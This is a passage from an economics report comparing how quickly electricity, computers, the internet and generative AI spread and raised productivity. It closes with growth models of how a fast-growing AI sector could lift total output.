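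Good institutions and electric motors would both affect many industries, so the breadth of the gains doesn't show which caused them. David and Wright's comparison between industries is better evidence. Industries that electrified more also gained more output per unit of capital, and the correlation strengthened over the decade. Plant-level records would allow a stronger test, but the original census returns for manufacturers no longer exist, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which uses records from North Carolina instead.

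The effect was much smaller in the whole economy than in manufacturing. In the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing, 14% in farming and 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole. Since manufacturing produced about a quarter of US output, a rise of four to five percentage points in its growth rate added roughly one point to national growth.

Even that may not have lasted. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966, after adjusting for changes in the quality of labour and capital.

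### Computers and Solow's remark

Businesses started using electronic computers in 1951, when the British catering company J. Lyons ran bakery accounts on a machine it had built. Around 1990, according to David, only about 10% of the world's firms used computers. US Census Bureau surveys first found a computer in half of American homes in 2000.

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had slowed while computers spread. According to David's 2000 paper, US output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

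One explanation was that there were still too few computers to matter. Growth accounting estimates an input's contribution by multiplying its share of national income by its growth rate. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware grew by 17% a year from 1987 to 1993 but earned only 0.9% of income, while software grew by 15% a year and earned 0.7%. The sum is

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points of growth a year.

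The stock of hardware grew 17% a year, doubling in under four and a half years, yet it added only about 0.15 percentage points to economic growth. David accepted that this might be right but pointed out that it didn't explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

He put more weight on how offices used computers. In the 1970s, firms began buying dedicated word processors for repetitive documents such as contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced them in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but a general-purpose machine needs a lot of adapting to any particular job. Owning one could cost a business ten times the purchase price. Employees used them to make letters and presentations look better, which did little to change how the office worked. Many firms used theirs as little more than terminals for an old mainframe, a role much like that of the motor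 in the Taftville basement.

Growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year in 1974–95 to about 3% in 1995–2004, then fell back to about 1.5% in 2004–12. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimate that information technology contributed about 0.8, 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points of annual growth in those three periods, or about half of the rise and slightly more than half of the fall.

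Nearly half of information technology's contribution came from the industries that make chips, computers and software. If a new computer is twice as fast as last year's and costs the same, statisticians record more output. Rapid progress in chips therefore raised measured productivity even if buyers gained little from their new machines. Gordon (2000), in *Does the “New Economy” Measure up to the Great Inventions*, argued that once he removed the temporary effects of the boom, underlying productivity growth had not revived outside durable-goods manufacturing, which includes computers. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, so the boom can't have been the whole explanation, but the fast growth ended within about four years of his paper.

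### The internet

Companies began selling dial-up internet access in about 1989. By 2001, half of American households were online, a year after half had a computer. A household that already owned a computer and a telephone line needed little more than a modem and a subscription to get online, whereas electric light had required power stations, street cables and new wiring in every house.

Business changed more slowly. Online orders made up about 1% of US retail sales in 2000 and only about 11% in 2019. A retailer could put up a website in a few weeks, but to sell mainly online it needed different warehouses, a delivery network and a way to handle returns, and it might be stuck with long leases on its stores.

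The internet's first years as a mass technology fell within the productivity boom of 1995–2004. Broadband, smartphones and cloud computing then spread while productivity growth slowed. Baily and colleagues say the modest growth of this later period should temper expectations of another boom. GDP leaves out some of the internet's benefits because search engines and messaging services are free to users.

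| | Electricity | Computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1882 | 1951 | about 1989 |
| Half adoption in the US | about 1919 (factory power) | 2000 (households) | 2001 (households) |
| Productivity growth rose | about 1919 | about 1995 | about 1995, together with computers |
| Rise in annual growth | 4–5 points in manufacturing, roughly 1 point overall | about 1.5 points | not separable from computers |
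| Length of the rise | 10 years | 9 years | not separable from computers |

Household adoption is a poor guide to when productivity growth rises. With computers and the internet, productivity growth began to rise about five years before half of homes had the technology, because the gains came mostly from how firms used it.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may exaggerate the delay. If a firm pays its staff to retrain, rewrite procedures or redesign a factory, their wages count as a cost. The improved organisation that results is as much an asset as a new machine, but statisticians don't count it as output. David made this argument about computers in 2000. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalised it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

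Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce can produce 100 units a year. For four years, it diverts some of its effort to reorganisation. Each unit of reorganisation raises what the economy can produce by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Reorganisation | Total output, including reorganisation | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | −4.0% |
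| 2 | 8 | 100.8 | 92.8 | −3.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 102.4 | 94.4 | +1.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 104 | 100 | +5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 104.8 | 104.8 | +4.8% |
| 6 | 0 | 104.8 | 104.8 | 0% |

On a graph, measured output dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like a J. Total output never falls, and it never grows by more than 1.6% a year. Measured growth is too low while firms build the invisible asset, and too high once they stop, because people return to ordinary production. At that stage, statisticians also overestimate total factor productivity growth, since they can't measure the asset that helps produce the extra output.

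Some evidence suggests that these hidden assets are large. When economists first compared individual companies, computers seemed to earn implausibly high returns. Most of the excess disappeared once they accounted for the skilled staff, training and reorganisation that went with the computers. Investors also valued computer-intensive companies well above the worth of their buildings and equipment.

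Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that if statisticians counted the intangible assets tied to hardware and software, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure. Spread over forty years, the difference would be less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. That would noticeably change estimates of how much computing raised productivity, but an error that size is too small to hide a period of explosive growth.

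The J-curve also makes a new technology hard to judge early. Weak productivity figures could mean that firms are building assets that will raise output later, or that they are wasting their money. A decade after Solow's remark, economists still disagreed about which was true of computers.

### Adoption lags across countries

The United States was among the first countries to use all three technologies, so its history leaves out much of the time they took to reach other countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones sooner.

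For many technologies, nobody recorded when each country first used them, so the researchers infer the date from how usage grew later. Older studies had counted the share of people or firms with a technology, which typically follows an S-shaped curve from nearly nobody to nearly everybody. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that this curve no longer fits when the data also reflect how much people use the technology, such as the number of telephone calls they make. A simplified version of the curve that Comin and his co-authors use instead is

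log of usage = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D).

Here, t is the current year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between the invention and its arrival in the country. The logarithm rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens out. Forty years after an invention, it rises three times as fast in a country with a 30-year lag as in one with a 10-year lag. Researchers can therefore estimate when the technology arrived by fitting the curve to later data. The constant a measures how intensively the country uses the technology.

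*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) uses both measures, for 25 technologies in 139 countries, to explain why incomes in rich and poor countries grew so far apart. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they did in the nineteenth century, but poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use them. A country with one power station and a few thousand customers has electricity, but benefits from it much less than a country where every factory and home has a connection.

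Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. The average lag was 41 years across the 57% of their estimates that were both plausible and statistically precise.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
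|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Adoption lags have become shorter. In advanced economies, the lag is about 0.7% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves in about a century. In developing economies, it is about 1.2% shorter, so it halves in less than 60 years. In earlier work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn linked fast adoption to education, openness to trade, the type of government and whether a country had already adopted the technology's predecessor.

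The shortest lags in the table probably exaggerate the trend. The data end in 2023, so the measured lag for a technology from 2009 can't exceed 14 years, even if the technology reaches the remaining countries much later. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Phone companies could also put 4G equipment on towers they already owned, while electricity had no existing network to build on.

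An average over countries can also overstate how long a technology takes to affect world output, because it gives a small, poor country as much weight as the United States. Advanced economies typically adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, and they produce much of the world's output. A technology with an average lag of 41 years can therefore affect world growth much sooner than that.

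These adoption lags end when a technology arrives in a country, but its economic effects can take much longer. Electricity took 49 years to reach the average country. It reached the US with almost no lag, yet electric motors took another 37 years to supply half of factory power there. If AI raises potential output quickly, measured growth will depend on how soon AI reaches each country and how long its economic effects then take.

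### Which inventions keep raising growth?

Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb, which gave a one-off gain, with the electric dynamo, which they treat as a general-purpose technology. The dynamo had a longer-lasting effect because it led to a series of gains. For example, motors made single-storey factories practical, and cheap power allowed steelmakers to melt scrap in electric furnaces. If the next invention starts to spread before the last one has finished spreading, growth stays higher for longer. The core technology can also improve in the meantime. As chips got cheaper, firms put them into more products, including toys.

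Baily and colleagues add another category, inventions that make research more productive, such as the microscope. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, which they call encouraging, but they expect it to take a long time to spread through the economy.

They expect inventions like the microscope to raise growth for good. But in Charles Jones's research equation, a one-off improvement in methods has an effect on growth that fades, as it does after a single jump in research effort. Growth would stay high only if the method itself kept improving, which AI might do but a microscope with a fixed design wouldn't.

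It can also be hard to classify an invention. The light bulb created the demand that paid for the first power stations. Edison's company then encouraged factories to buy motors because its generators were mostly idle during the day. Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants. David and Wright worried that such lists were growing too long and suspected that history was too short for so many separate revolutions. More importantly, a technology's presence on the list is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Electricity and computers are among the least controversial entries, yet each raised the growth of the whole US economy by only about one or two percentage points.

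### What if the delays had been shorter?

Faster adoption would have concentrated these gains in fewer years without making them much larger. The boom of 1995–2004 raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for nine years, which left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. If firms had made all the same changes in one year, growth would have been about 14 points higher that year and no higher afterwards.

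Manufacturing's 76% gain in total factor productivity in the 1920s comes closer to the scenario. If every sector had made the same gain in a single year, the economy would have grown by about 76%. That is within the 70–100% range, but the growth would have happened only once.

In the historical record, technologies that left most of the work to people took decades to raise productivity, and the gains were one or two percentage points. People still had to tend motor-driven looms and decide what to write on word processors. Firms could keep buying motors and computers, but they soon ran short of people to use them. AI that needs people to run it would face the same limit, and firms would have to reorganise around it much as they did around the earlier machines. If AI and robots could also do the work that those machines left to people, growth could go far beyond anything in this record once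 firms had built enough robots.

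## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. About 62% of working-age adults used it by mid-2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But only about a fifth of US firms report using AI, and for nearly every kind of task, most of the workers who do it still do so without AI. Programmers have changed their work the most, but AI has increased the amount of code they write far more than the number of programs they release.

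### People

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked Americans about AI in almost the same words that government interviewers had used to ask about computers in 1984. They dated personal computers from the IBM PC in 1981 and AI from ChatGPT in late 2022, because these were the first mass-market products. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives corresponding figures for the internet, which economists usually say reached the mass market in 1995.

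| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the mass market | 1981 | 1995 | 2022 |
| Adults using it | 20% after three years | 20% after two years | 39% after two years |
| Workers using it for their job | 25% after three years | not measured separately | 27% after two years |

AI at first spread through workplaces only about as fast as the computer did, but it has since spread faster. Bick, Blandin and Deming now estimate that about a third of workers used AI at work in 2024 and that 45.2% did in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Computers reached a similar share of American workers in about 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC. Use of AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the same researchers' *Generative Artificial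 Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

The choice of starting dates makes AI and the internet look somewhat faster than they were. The internet took about eight years to reach a fifth of Americans, counting from the first dial-up services in about 1989. Banks and advertisers had also used other kinds of AI for years before ChatGPT. But price is the larger difference. A household had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

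Because AI is so cheap to try, the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily, as reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Surveys also disagree about whether use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one that found a recent fall, while Gallup and Bick's team found continued growth. In a later version of their paper, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used AI during 1% to 7% of all working hours in late 2024, whereas a secretary with a word processor in 1984 might have used it for most of the day.

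### Firms

Since 2023, the US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses whether they use AI. The original question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. By that definition, about 5% of firms used AI in early 2024 and about 9% in mid-2025, a share in line with what firms had predicted six months earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026).

On 17 November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI in any business function. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write advertisements, but not to make bread, could now answer yes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms answered yes by the end of the year. Much of the increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would misleadingly show adoption roughly doubling in a few months. Poleg therefore charts the two definitions separately. But adoption was also growing before the change, and Allen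 calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It averaged just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed. If the share kept rising by about three percentage points every six months, half of firms would use AI by around 2031. Adoption usually speeds up before it slows, so they may get there sooner.

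There is no good figure for computer use at the same age. Paul David estimated that a tenth of the world's firms used computers around 1990, nine years after the IBM PC came out. This suggests that AI is spreading faster, but his estimate includes many firms in poor countries.

Most firms are small, so the share of firms also understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. A survey of senior managers gives a much higher share of employment, 78%. TechInformed attributes the gap between 18% and 78% to early adoption by large employers, but that can explain only the difference between 18% and 32%, because the 32% figure already accounts for firm size. The rest of the gap probably exists because the surveys asked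 different people different questions.

### Changes to the work itself

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured how much workers use AI in particular jobs. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for. Nearly 14,000 people answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

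More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations. The share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six, and in no individual task. Use was highest in data analysis and writing, and lowest in manual work and personal services. People who did the same task differed greatly in whether they used AI for it.

The researchers found that experienced users had extended AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose job included one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which each further use takes little extra effort. If so, existing users will apply AI to more tasks even if few new people start using it. But the same pattern would appear if enthusiastic people started earlier and tried more things.

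Employers have begun to adapt jobs to AI, with little visible effect on pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. Most employers in the affected occupations encouraged the use of chatbots or had introduced their own, and new tasks such as generating content with AI were widespread. The study ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

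According to Tom's Hardware, Gallup found that 27% of American employees at firms using AI reported large or very large disruption to their workplace in the past year, compared with 12% at other firms. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since large firms are more likely to adopt it and may reorganise more often anyway.

### A company that tried to double its output

Software is a good place to look for faster work, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before they are added to a program. It paid for AI coding tools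 and did not limit their use.

The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had not changed. If one developer's output rose by 30% in a month when these colleagues' output rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute only the difference to AI.

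This comparison reduces the gain to a factor of 1.46. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and more productive developers may have used it more. Different statistical methods give average gains of about 14% to 42% over the whole period after adoption. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and had a lot of new code.

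The gain also took time. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. AI models also improved over those months, and the study can't separate the effect of better models from that of the developers' growing experience. Output rose by 44% in collections of code started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise wasn't statistically clear. New factories and old mills differed in a similar way in the 1920s, but the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

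The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Managers used AI reviewers to meet much of the extra demand. The share of pull requests that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss bad code that causes trouble a year later.

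### From code to finished programs

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

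| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Three generations of AI coding tools have each increased the number of commits programmers make. Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

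Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. The 180% figure includes agents that work alone. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the increase is 140% for commits and 30% for releases, which is still a large gap.

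Demirer and colleagues think human work slows the later stages, because people still have to review the changes, test the product and decide whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for reviewers. In a simple formula with that elasticity, where code and human effort start out equally important, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

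They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose sharply in two of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use, so it can't show how much the extra code was worth to a business like the one He and colleagues studied.

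Neither study was a randomised experiment, and programmers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. The matching only partly corrects for this. Still, most of the decline from one stage to the next occurs among the same developers using the same tools, so a burst of enthusiasm would not easily explain why they wrote so much more code than they released.

### Building data centres and using AI

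Building an AI data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if its computers then stand idle, but using AI adds to GDP only if people produce more or better things with it.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $412 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. However high this spending is, it adds to GDP growth only in years when it rises. If the five companies increased it by half, the extra $206 billion would add about 0.65 percentage points to growth, provided that everything they bought came from the United States. The actual contribution would be smaller, because many of the chips and servers come from Asia and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Some of the money also goes on warehouses and on data centres abroad.

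Surveys offer a rough estimate of how AI use affects productivity. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues asked workers how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours on average. About 26% of workers used AI, so the saving across the workforce was 1.4% of hours, which the researchers estimate could raise productivity by 1.1%.

The share of workers using AI has grown by about two-fifths since 2024. If each user still saves as much time as in 2024, the potential productivity gain is now about 1.5%, or 0.4 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Information technology contributed about twice that to annual US productivity growth from 1974 to 1995, when economists were struggling to find the effect of computers in productivity statistics.

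The true figure could be higher, because the tools have improved. Poleg notes that reported time savings have been rising, though slowly. The figure could also be lower, because workers may not use the time they save to produce more, and they can misjudge how much they save. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster.

Managers give mixed answers too. Tom's Hardware cites a survey of executives in which more than 80% of firms using AI saw no gain in productivity. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found positive effects that varied by industry and that firms expected to strengthen in 2026. These results are compatible if most gains are still small, because a manager would hardly notice if employees saved half an hour a week.

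A gain of a few tenths of a percentage point is well within the normal variation of national productivity growth, so even a good year would be weak evidence that AI was responsible. Faster growth in total factor productivity outside the industries that make chips and build data centres would be better evidence. The economist Robert Gordon applied the same test to computers in 2000.

### Do devices or organisations set the pace?

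Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who was then a visiting fellow at Google, argued that AI would affect the economy sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. Stackpole summarises his reasons in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*. People couldn't use electricity until power lines were built, but they already have the devices and internet connections that AI needs, and they can give it instructions in ordinary language. In a 2023 survey that McAfee cites, 28% of respondents already used generative AI at work, more than half of them without their employer's formal approval.

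Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI expects new AI abilities to spread within a year or two, and possibly within months. One reason is that AI can help people fit new abilities into their work. OpenAI can also add an ability to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already have, and tell them about it the next day. Edelman thinks firms that keep paying staff to check good AI work would lose customers to cheaper rivals. But her colleague Jaime Sevilla thought people would still want engineers to review most code.

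The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Even if a model improves overnight, a firm may need years to change its procedures and train its staff. They also reject the comparison with personal computers, because it doesn't account for how cheap AI is to try and how few hours people use it. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than PCs when measured by hours of use.

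They argue that safety requirements add to the delay. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes detected sepsis only after the doctor had. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, even if the public adopts AI apps quickly.

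McAfee's argument explains the rapid growth in users well, but it doesn't show that firms will reorganise as quickly. He expects AI's deepest effects to come when people redesign whole organisations. Access to the technology isn't enough to ensure wide use at work. Europeans have smartphones and fast internet, as Americans do, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer of them use AI at work. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms explain an important part of the gap, and use is also higher where firms manage staff differently and encourage them to use AI.

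The software company's experience partly supports both sides. It removed every limit on AI use and still needed ten months to double its output. Yet when human reviewers became overloaded, it moved much of their work to AI within months, as Edelman would predict and Sevilla would not. The company mostly had to change its software and rules, whereas the factory owners needed new buildings for electric motors.

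Few other businesses could change as easily as software development. Programmers can test their work in minutes and reverse a bad change, and no regulator has to approve it first. A drug company has to wait for patients to respond to a treatment, and a carmaker has to retool a production line. AI may shorten the planning for both, but they would still have to wait for trials and machinery long after their office staff had started using AI.

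## How quickly can a fast-growing AI sector lift the whole economy?

If AI output doubled every year and could replace human output, the whole economy's annual growth rate would rise from 5% to 70% in about five and a half years. Slow adoption would delay the rise more than lengthen it, unless industries adopted AI at very different times. This estimate is arithmetic based on assumptions about how fast AI output grows and how easily it replaces human work.

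### Adding AI output to human output

Suppose AI and people produce the same kinds of things, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose also that human output stays constant and AI output doubles every year. The economy then grows each year by the amount AI was producing at the start of that year, so its growth rate equals AI's share of output at the start of the year.

| Year | AI output at start | Human output | Growth during the year | Total at year's end (start = 1) |
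|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 95 | 10% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 20 | 95 | 17% | 1.35 |
| 4 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 | 46% | 2.55 |
| 6 | 160 | 95 | 63% | 4.15 |
| 7 | 320 | 95 | 77% | 7.35 |
| 8 | 640 | 95 | 87% | 13.8 |
| 9 | 1,280 | 95 | 93% | 26.6 |
| 10 | 2,560 | 95 | 96% | 52.2 |

The economy ends the decade 52 times larger, close to the 55 times it would reach if growth rose in equal steps.

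The ratio of AI output to human output doubles every year. It rises from 5/95 when growth is 5% to 70/30 when growth is 70%. That is a 44-fold increase, which takes about 5.5 doublings, or 5.5 years. Growth reaches 95% after about 8.5 years but never quite reaches 100%, because people still produce some of the output.

Christiano used this reasoning in comments under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post argued that AI might barely affect GDP until it was about to transform the economy, so output could double in one year without first having doubled over four. Christiano gave an example in which AI output triples every year. If human output is constant, the economy's growth rate is twice AI's share of output, so the economy first doubles in the year that starts with AI and human output equal. Four years before that, AI output was only 1/81 of human output. Total output grew by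 a factor of 1.98 over those four years, and a little growth in human output would take that past two. Tripling is therefore about the fastest AI growth that still lets the economy double over four years before it doubles in one. He put the chance that the economy would not double over four years first at 40–50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share when growth is 5% | From 5% to 70% growth | From 5% to 100% growth |
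|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 6.7% | 9.4 years | never |
| 2 | 5% | 5.5 years | never |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 1.7% | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |

The wait before the rise can be longer than the rise itself. Another comment under the post starts with AI output worth $9 billion a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion. If that output doubled annually, it would take about nine years to add 5% a year to world output. Starting with twice as much AI output would shorten the wait by a year but wouldn't change how long the rise takes.

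Nobody knows AI's current share of the economy precisely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a figure of $350 billion for computing and AI services, but says the total is probably much larger and that AI can't be separated cleanly from the rest of the IT industry. An error by a factor of four in the share would move the start of the rise by two years.

Human output will probably grow too. If it grows by 3% a year, AI has to supply only two percentage points when total growth is 5%. The rise from 5% then starts with a smaller AI sector, and growth takes seven years to reach 70% and about ten to reach 95%.

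### Closing the gap to potential output

The first model counts only what AI actually produces, so it leaves out how long firms take to adopt it. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, described such delays in two ways. They wanted to explain why education mattered, having noticed that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner. In their first model, firms use the technology that was available a fixed number of years earlier. In the second, they close a fixed fraction of the gap between the technology they use and the best available. Applied to output, the second model is

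dY/dt = k(P − Y).

Y is actual output, P is potential output and k is the fraction of the gap that closes per year.

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post, applies this idea to AI that can do everything a person can, including physical work through robots. He assumes that potential output doubles every year and that half of any gap takes 20 years to close, which he considers a very conservative reading of research on how technologies spread. That makes k about 0.035. If actual and potential output both start at 1, the solution after t years is

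Y = (1/21) × 2^t + (20/21) × 2^(−t/20).

| Years after potential starts doubling | Potential output | Actual output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 15% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.24 | 28% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.59 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.32 | 64% |
| 6 | 64 | 3.82 | 79% |
| 8 | 256 | 12.9 | 94% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49.4 | 99% |

Growth rises from 5% to 70% in about four and a half years, despite the 20-year lag. Cunningham correctly says that output would be well above twice its starting level after five years. Cunningham also says output would roughly double every year from then on, but this is slightly early, since growth doesn't pass 90% until about the eighth year.

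A long lag lowers output but not its eventual growth rate, because the gap between output and potential widens until closing even a small fraction of it each year adds a lot relative to current output. In this example, output settles at 1/21 of potential, which puts it about 4.4 years behind. The gap is then 20 times current output, so closing it at a rate of 0.035 a year makes output grow at a continuous rate of 0.69, doubling annually. Cunningham makes a similar point about regulation. If potential doubles annually, a rule that held output at half its potential would put output one year behind, and regulators would have to keep tightening the rule to slow growth any further.

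Changing the lag makes surprisingly little difference.

| Time to close half the gap | Output's eventual share of potential | Years behind potential | Growth reaches 70% after | From 5% to 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1/11 | 3.5 | 4.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 years | 1/21 | 4.4 | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 40 years | 1/41 | 5.4 | 6.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 80 years | 1/81 | 6.3 | 7.5 years | 5.2 years |

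Each doubling of the lag adds about one year to the wait before the rise, but only 0.2 to 0.6 years to the rise itself. The two models are nearly the same because in both, one part of output doubles every year while the rest hardly changes. If potential doubles annually from the start, a lag of this kind cannot extend the rise from 5% to 70% beyond about 5.5 years.

### Would adoption speed up that much?

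In this model, an economy grows faster the further it falls behind, and a rough test against poor countries suggests that the model overstates this effect. Suppose a country produces a twentieth of what the best available technology would allow, which is about the size of the larger consumption gaps that Benjamin Jones described. With Cunningham's k, its economy should grow by about 65% in the first year, but the East Asian economies that caught up fastest grew by only 8–10% a year.

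The comparison is somewhat unfair because income gaps also reflect a lack of capital and poor government. But a smaller k doesn't solve the problem. If k were low enough to give that country 10% growth, closing half the gap would take about 130 years, yet an economy whose potential doubled every year would still reach 70% growth after about eight years. The formula produces this result for almost any value of k.

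Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared it with a logistic version, in which adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Growth from catching up is then

c × (1 − Y/P),

where c measures how quickly the technology spreads. The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so catching up never adds more than c to growth. One reason for such a limit is that very advanced technology may not suit a country with little capital and few skilled workers. Another is that people learn about a technology from others who already use it, so adoption is slow while users are few.

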